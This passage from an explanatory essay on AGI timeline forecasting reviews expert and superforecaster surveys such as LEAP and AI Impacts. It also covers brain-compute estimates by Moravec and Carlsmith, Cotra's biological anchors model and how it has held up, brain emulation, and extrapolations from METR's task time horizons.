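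If respondents gave the later date because they had worked through examples, 2116 is the more carefully considered answer and 2047 is too early. If they were thinking about adoption, 2116 is not a forecast of what machines will be able to do. Averaging the two dates would make sense under neither explanation. The 10% dates are more robust, since they differed by only ten years in 2023.

The phrasing of the question about tasks also affected forecasts, though less. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put that year 17 years away. Those asked for its chance of arriving by fixed dates gave answers that put the 50% point 34 years away. The published estimate of 2047 gives the two equal weight because nobody knows which way of asking produces better forecasts.

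### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most recent large survey with questions about dates is wave 8 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs the panel and regularly asks it new questions. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

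For this wave, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happened.

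In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Experts think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They give a one-in-five chance that it doesn't, or at least that the panel won't agree that it has. The overall chance of AGI by a given year is therefore the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

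| By the year | Chance, supposing it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Drawing a straight line between them puts the unconditional median, where the chance reaches 50%, in 2057. The true figure is probably slightly earlier, because the widening gaps between the quartiles suggest that more of the probability falls near the start of the interval. The calculation also treats the group's median answers as one person's beliefs. The institute gives no quartiles for superforecasters, so their median is harder to correct. Multiplying their answers in the same way gives about a 40% chance by 2047, so their unconditional median must be some years later.

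LEAP's median of 2057 is surprisingly late compared with the 2023 survey's 2047, because LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI in almost every way. It doesn't have to do physical work, it can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and it can cost more than a person. The LEAP panel had also seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The later date is most likely due to who was asked, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The detailed definition may also matter, if it makes people think about specific occupations as the "every occupation" question did.

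Superforecasters seem to have raised their estimates a lot. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, while the participating experts gave 45.5%. The questions differ, but the superforecasters' estimate for mid-century has since roughly doubled, and on LEAP it is now slightly higher than the experts'.

The institute also asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, a total of 35% for something at least as important as agriculture. The median expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, so many of them evidently think that AI could transform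 society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. Among people who answered both times, the average level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP's question about AGI asks when a majority of panellists will agree, so it is partly a question about the panel. A dispute about this method began with an earlier wave. In that wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

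*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objects that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't give him a 55% chance of winning the election. Likewise, a panellist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" and nearly all the rest "slow" would answer 23%, but would think it almost impossible that most of the panel would choose "rapid".

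A co-author of the LEAP report replied that the method lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. No measurement will settle whether progress was "rapid", but predictions can be compared with the panel's verdict in 2030. The co-author also maintained that the results could stand as the probability that reality best matches a description. The institute nevertheless later reworded the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, argued that many respondents had probably misread such a long and complicated question. It recommended asking for the probability directly, alongside other questions that can be scored. The LEAP team held that the problem didn't affect the report's main findings.

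The objection about vote shares is correct, but it doesn't apply to wave 8, where panellists gave a probability and a year. Their answers still combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about other people's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, and expects the panel to argue about it for five years, should answer 2050. A long argument is plausible, since in the dispute over the 2030 question, critics called even the "slow" description close to AGI, while the report's author said that some people thought AI had already achieved it. The LEAP dates are therefore more likely to be later than the panellists' own dates for AGI than earlier, though an easily impressed majority could agree too soon.

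### Dates since May 2026

LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the wave's forecasts of catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, and gives no new date for AGI. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This opinion about what should happen is compatible with almost any timeline.

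The wave 8 respondents therefore gave their dates before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and much else that happened in the second half of 2026. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had since brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Lifland and colleagues made a similar change the same month. If researchers respond as they did after ChatGPT, the next large survey will give earlier dates too. But these small groups already gave much earlier dates than most researchers, so their revisions are a poor guide to how much everyone else will change theirs.

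### AI safety leaders

People who work on the dangers of advanced AI expect it much sooner than LEAP's experts do. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people connected with a 2026 summit on existential security, who responded in February and agreed to share their answers. Each gave a median date for AGI, and the middle half of those dates ran from about 2032 to 2037. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half of researchers' median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

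Part of the difference may be due to the milestones, since automating every occupation is harder than achieving most versions of AGI. But the narrow range of dates is largely a result of who attended the summit on existential security. As one reader commented under the survey, people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make AI safety their career. Those who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit.

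Members of a group can give similar median dates even when each is very uncertain. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo, who is hardly a sceptic, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 but did not reach 90% until 2195.

### The public

On most LEAP questions the public expects less from AI than experts do. The public's average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 was 7.25, barely changed since the previous summer. The institute reweights its sample to match the American population, but many participants had been especially engaged in earlier research, so they have probably thought more about forecasting than most Americans have.

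In Wave 8, the institute also asked all three groups about AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The institute used measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, at a success rate of 80%. When the survey opened, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours.

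| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for tasks of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups almost agree about 2026 but differ by up to nine years about what comes next. The public's two answers are difficult to reconcile. They imply one doubling in eight months, from 1.5 hours to 3, and then a decade for about 1.4 more doublings, from 3 hours to 8. Nothing in the recent trend suggests such a sharp slowdown. People may have had another reason to expect one, but they more likely answered each question separately without comparing the answers. The experts' forecasts also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one. While the survey was still open, METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

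### Who answers

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the dates AI researchers gave for HLMI, and the 2016 survey found the same. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were, however, only 69% as likely as the average person contacted to take part in the 2023 survey. When the 2016 respondents estimated how far their own field had come, veterans' answers implied much longer timelines than newcomers' did. If researchers based their HLMI dates on the progress they had seen, those dates should also differ by experience, so they apparently base them on something else.

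Where people studied matters more. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until HLMI, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Many of those who had studied in Asia were by then working elsewhere, so where respondents worked can't fully explain the gap. By 2023 the difference between Asia and everywhere else had shrunk to 11 years.

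A person's technical speciality seems to make little difference, since the forecasts of Walsh's AI and robotics experts were only four years apart. The choice of conference matters a good deal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two general AI conferences, and attendees of the AGI conferences had also given earlier dates in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Most people who attend such conferences already think human-level AI is worth discussing, which may explain their earlier dates.

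AI Impacts tried to prevent the same bias in who replied. It described the survey only vaguely in the invitation, and offered $50 after a trial showed that payment brought in more people. In 2016 Grace and colleagues also looked up 399 researchers who hadn't replied, and found that they differed little from respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This rules out a large bias connected with any of those characteristics, but researchers who find the subject silly may still have been less likely to reply.

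### How much thought an answer reflects

The 2016 survey took about twelve minutes and covered much more than dates. Few people can have spent more than a minute or two on when machines would outperform humans at everything, and some of the results seem to reflect that. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do every occupation in 104 years, but the occupation of AI researcher only in 109, which is impossible because AI research is one of the occupations. The small number of respondents may explain this five-year discrepancy, but it can't explain the much larger one between these answers and the 30 years that respondents from Asia gave for every task.

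In 2023, 196 participants gave AI a lower probability of having reached a milestone by a later year than by an earlier one. Because this is inconsistent, Grace and colleagues removed those answers. They also asked 671 people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only 10% said "a lot", although the dates were spread over more than a century. Most researchers seem not to know how unusual their view is, which suggests that they seldom discuss it.

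The average of many poor guesses can be fairly good, because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. The gap between the dates given for tasks and for occupations is an error of this kind. The wording of the question shifted the whole group's answers by decades, and asking ten times as many people would only have measured the two incompatible dates more precisely.

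LEAP requires more effort from its panellists, who answer regularly and explain their reasoning. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. Despite the extra thought, the experts still disagree. Differences between them account for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. In 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The following year, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

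No one can yet tell which experts' predicted dates deserve more trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, because it has not happened. Superforecasters have a track record, but mostly on political questions that were settled within months or a few years.

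## Comparisons with the brain and with evolution

Forecasters can base their dates on the human brain, which shows that a physical system can think as people do, instead of asking people for predictions. If researchers can estimate how much computation a brain performs, and how much went into producing one, they can ask when AI developers will be able to afford as much. The resulting date doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how AI research is going, but it does depend on many other guesses.

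### The retina as a yardstick

The best-known early estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. His estimate takes three steps:

1. The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second.
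2. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ (a billion) instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

A few supercomputers of the time were within a factor of a hundred of 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore looked for the year in which that speed would cost about $1,000, and the price trend pointed to the 2020s.

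Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the chess-playing power that Moravec's figure implied for the whole brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent reason to pick a thirtieth, so the agreement is a weak test of the estimate.

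In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls his earlier, lower estimates. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply them in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. He reached his final figure, 10¹⁴, by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. This hardly changed the date, because computing had meanwhile become cheaper faster than he expected. His predicted date had moved back since 1974 mostly because he stopped expecting anyone to fund an effort on the Apollo scale.

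Moravec also answered AI veterans who expected human-level machines to take centuries. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the typical AI program still ran on a machine doing about a million instructions a second, because research groups bought ever cheaper computers instead of faster ones. He therefore considered slow progress in those decades a poor guide to the future. This is a good reply to anyone extrapolating from the 1970s, but it doesn't apply to Hanson's survey, whose respondents described the twenty years after about 1992, when the computers used for AI were getting faster.

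The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. By 2020 a $10,000 graphics chip could perform up to 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, but having that hardware was not enough to produce human-level AI.

### How much the brain computes

The retina turned out to be an unreliable basis for estimating the brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, points out that it does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though this may be far more computation than the task requires.

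Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, relied mainly on a different method, which counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks this would also roughly cover learning and the brain's other signalling.

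He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These are estimates of how much computation would be sufficient, and a better design than the brain's might need far less.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec's method estimates the price of a computer that could run a mind, but not the cost of finding the program. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that cost in a 2020 draft report. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To make this measurable, she asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have such an effect once many copies of it were at work. She thought this model could be somewhat less capable overall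 than a person.

She started with Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and multiplied it by ten. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she explained that a transformative model might need less than a whole human mind, but that the things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are less efficient than eyes. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, criticized this step because most of her comparisons, such as kidneys with dialysis machines, had little to do with the state of machine learning, so they would have led to much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

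Cotra then used six methods, which she called anchors, to estimate the computation needed for training. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises her figures, all of which are for training with the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
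| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

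The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

**Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because human designs are inefficient and partly because machine-learning models had always needed more practice than people to learn a task. She was right not to take the raw figure literally, because Google trained its language model PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and it was nowhere near human level.

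Cotra reasons that a newborn's brain already contains a very good learning algorithm, and that developers may have to repeat the evolutionary search that produced it. She assumed that the average ancestor during that search was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. In a passage quoted by Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, she multiplies about 10²¹ nematodes by 10⁴ FLOP per second each to get 10²⁵ FLOP per second. That is slightly more than all living human brains combined. Over roughly a billion years, the total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the 10⁷⁶ implied by Hanson's 372 years.

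The **genome anchor** lies between the other two. The genome holds less than a billion bytes, so a model with one parameter (a number that training adjusts) per byte would be small. Cotra supposed that developers could search for the right settings much more efficiently than evolution did, but that each trial would take years of simulated life. She gave the idea little weight because nobody builds models that way.

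**Neural networks.** Cotra gave most of the weight to training a brain-sized model by ordinary machine learning. The computation required is the model's computation per second of experience, multiplied by the number of examples it needs and by the length of each example in seconds, which she called the effective horizon. A model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately, while one playing StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first. Nobody knew which was closer to what transformative AI would need, so her horizons ran from one second to 32 years. For the medium anchor, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and a typical horizon of nine hours imply about 10¹⁴ examples.

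### From a requirement to a year

The last step was to work out when a developer could afford each requirement. A simplified version for the medium-horizon anchor goes as follows:

1. Training takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve this every two years, up to a total improvement of a thousandfold. They reach that limit in 2040, leaving 3 × 10³¹.
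2. A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and twice as much every two and a half years. By 2044 it buys about 8 × 10¹⁹.
3. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. If that economy produced $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, spending hits the ceiling in about 2042 and stands at roughly $430 billion in 2044.
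4. In 2044, $430 billion at 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar buys about 3.4 × 10³¹ FLOP, just over the requirement.

So the computation in the middle estimate for this anchor becomes affordable in about 2044. Cotra repeated this calculation for a range of values for every anchor and combined the weighted results. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

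The choice of anchor affects the date much less than the spread between the anchors suggests. The evolution anchor requires 10⁴¹ FLOP, about three million times as much as the medium anchor. But Cotra allowed for larger algorithmic gains with the evolution anchor, and the same arithmetic then makes it affordable in the late 2070s, only about 35 years after the medium anchor. She also found that giving all six anchors equal weight barely moved the median. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model was really a wrapper around the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He was right that this assumption drives the result, but working out what a trend implies can be useful even without proof that the trend will last.

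### What happened to the forecast

Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its numbers were "very much in flux". By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared her assumptions with what had happened since.

Most of her inputs had held up well. AI had improved largely because developers used more computing, as she expected. She was also fairly close on both prices and spending, although *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, an earlier review, had called $1 billion for a training run in 2025 too high. Her largest error was to assume that algorithms became about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently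 algorithms use it) grew 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. A millionfold increase therefore takes less than six years instead of eleven.

Cotra had said this was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a study which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that, because researchers can work directly on improving results on a narrow test but not on "being transformative". Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like matching an old image classifier.

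More recent estimates agree on a faster pace. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three in which the computing required halves every six to eight months. They provide less independent confirmation than they appear to, because one concerns training, one comes from the prices of open models, and one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

The worked example shows that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress is not enough. At a threefold improvement every year, algorithms would have reached Cotra's thousandfold limit on algorithmic gains by 2026. If nothing else changed, the medium anchor would still become affordable in about 2044, because the remaining progress would have to come from cheaper computing and higher spending. Without the limit, the date is about 2032. Faster growth in computing would also bring the date forward. Computing has recently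 grown about 3.6-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold after 2025 in the example, but companies can't multiply their spending at that pace for very long.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that also includes AI speeding up AI research. With his original inputs, the model gave full automation of the economy in about 2040. *Takeoff speeds update* made a fuller correction to this model using newer data, which moved the date to 2030.

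The retrospective calls Cotra's date wrong because it is about twenty years later than most current forecasts, and describes the corrected date as convincing partly because it "matches the current vibes". Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, so nobody can say how far off she was. Events since her forecast have refuted one of her inputs, which is a better reason than current opinion to expect an earlier date. Her median could in principle still turn out right if progress in algorithms stalled.

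The model also understated the uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, observed that it used fixed rates of progress for prices and algorithms. If Cotra had given each rate a range, the probability of early dates would have been above 8%. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, questions whether a single calculation is the right tool under such deep uncertainty, and favours mapping out several possible paths and how to respond to each. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already felt "much too conservative" by March.

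### Whether computing power supplies a design

The main objection to all these estimates is that human-level AI may be held up by a lack of ideas rather than of computing power, in which case hardware trends can't be used to predict when it will arrive. This objection is much older than Cotra's report. In the 1970s Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI. He thought the field lacked ideas, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

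The objection is very strong against Moravec's calculation but weaker against Cotra's, because training uses computation to find a design. A developer starts with a network whose parameters are random, measures how badly it does on some examples, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a program that nobody wrote or would have known how to write. Carlsmith similarly says that training "turns computation and data" into software.

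The success of language models is good evidence for this reply, but people still have to choose the kind of network and supply the examples and feedback. Cotra acknowledged that suitable data and training environments might be scarce even when computing was affordable. A search can find only what its feedback rewards, and checking a proof is much easier than judging whether a ten-year plan was wise.

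Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, drew a different conclusion from the importance of ideas. He distrusted the whole method because he expected a new approach to make the quantities it relied on irrelevant, much as no amount of effort could have built an aeroplane in 1900 but people were building them routinely by 1920. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report doesn't make. Cotra claimed only that training one enormous model might work, not that developers would have to build AI that way. No new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning so far, but he was right that there were more ways for the date to be early than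 late.

Evolution produced human minds without any understanding, so a large enough blind search can produce human-level AI even if researchers never find clever ideas. It is hard to say how large. Sempere argues that 10⁴¹ FLOP may be too low, because a developer would also have to simulate the world in which animals evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* gives lower figures, using energy to set upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP on the animals' own computation.

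Our own existence is only weak evidence that repeating evolution's search would produce intelligence again, because every species that asks how it evolved lives on a planet where the search succeeded, even if it failed on almost every other planet. In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom thought that convergent evolution helps to address this problem, since fairly complex cognition appeared separately in animals as distantly related as crows and octopuses. This suggests that the early steps depended less on luck, but it is little evidence about the last step, from clever animals to people.

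### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would do without a search by copying a design that already works. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares it to moving old software to a new computer. Instead of working out what the program does and rewriting it, an engineer can write an emulator that imitates the old machine, and then run the program unchanged. He lists three requirements:

- a scan of a brain, detailed enough to record its cells and their connections
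- a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones
- a computer fast enough to run all the models together

Hanson expected all three within roughly a century. He expected emulation to come first because a scan would capture the mind's many details without anyone having to understand them or write them by hand. This argument depends on his estimate that the alternative would take two to four centuries, and the success of training has since undermined that estimate.

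Emulating a brain probably also needs far more computing than writing a program that can do the same tasks would require. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second allows about 1,000 for each neuron, which he thought was "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". One line of research suggests that imitating a single neuron might take a large neural network. If so, Carlsmith puts the total for the brain at about 10²¹ FLOP per second, some 2,500 times the speed of Fugaku, a billion-dollar supercomputer of 2020.

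Scanning has made progress, though on very small brains. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with roughly 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. By Moravec's figure of 1,500 cubic centimetres, a human brain has 1.5 million times the volume of that sample.

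Modelling the cells may be harder than mapping them. A wiring diagram records which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs or how the connections change with experience. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that scientists could not reliably measure how a neuron transforms its inputs while an animal is behaving. For decades after biologists mapped the worm, nobody used the map to build a simulation that behaved convincingly like a worm. Results for the fly are more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues applied the same very simple model to every neuron in the fly map and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But predicting part of a reflex is far from reproducing everything a fly does, let alone a particular person's memories.

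AI already does most of the tracing of neurons through the microscope images, while people correct its mistakes. Better AI should therefore speed up brain mapping, so emulation is more likely to come after human-level AI than before it.

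## Measured performance of AI systems

Tests measure what AI systems can already do, which surveys and estimates of the brain's computing power do not. To turn test results into a timeline, a forecaster picks a test, works out how fast scores have been rising, decides what score would count as the milestone, and calculates when the trend would reach it. People argue mostly about the speed of the trend, but the choice of test and target score can change the forecast date just as much.

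Many forecasters start from METR's time horizons, which measure AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and that researchers and businesspeople constantly repost the graph.

### How METR measures a time horizon

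METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the result.
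2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools to act on a computer, tries each task six times from scratch. Staff look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes 80%.

The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply that *b* is about 0.8.

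A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and for GPT-5 it mostly reflected which tasks the model could do. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

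The people in step 1 started each task without knowing the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often need much less time.

### The latest values

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and finds that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, put the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises reporting that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that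 the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months.

The newest estimates are the least certain. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, but the latest models failed few tasks even in the new set, and in May it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

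METR's November update added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Nobody wants to pay enough people to spend weeks on each task, and Faisal reports that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

### From three hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Suppose the milestone is a working month at the same success rate:

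1. A working year of 2,000 hours makes a month about 167 hours.
2. That is 54 times as long as 3.1 hours, or about 5.75 doublings.
3. At four months per doubling, 5.75 doublings take 23 months and end in April 2028.
4. At seven months per doubling, they take 40 months and end in September 2029.

The same calculation for other targets gives a wide range of dates.

| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
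|---|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| A working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

Choosing a year-long task as the target instead of a week-long one delays the projected date by about two to three years. For most of these targets, the choice between the two doubling times changes the date by less than that. There is no special reason to equate any one of the targets with human-level AI. Few people ever do a year-long task alone and without advice, so the longest target may be beyond what a human mind can do.

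The required success rate matters at least as much. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, compared with 25 minutes at 80%. The difference is 5.7 doublings, almost exactly the same as between three hours and a working month. So if newer models' curves are about as steep, AI will be able to do a job that needs 99% reliability two to three years later than if 80% were enough. The 30-second figure is rough, since a few broken tasks could change it a lot.

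### Whether every doubling is equally hard

A straight line on METR's graph shows steady progress only if each doubling of task length is the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The best models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the speed-up in those years may come from the time scale rather than faster progress. The scale can't explain the growth since then, because difficulty outside this range rises much as METR assumed.

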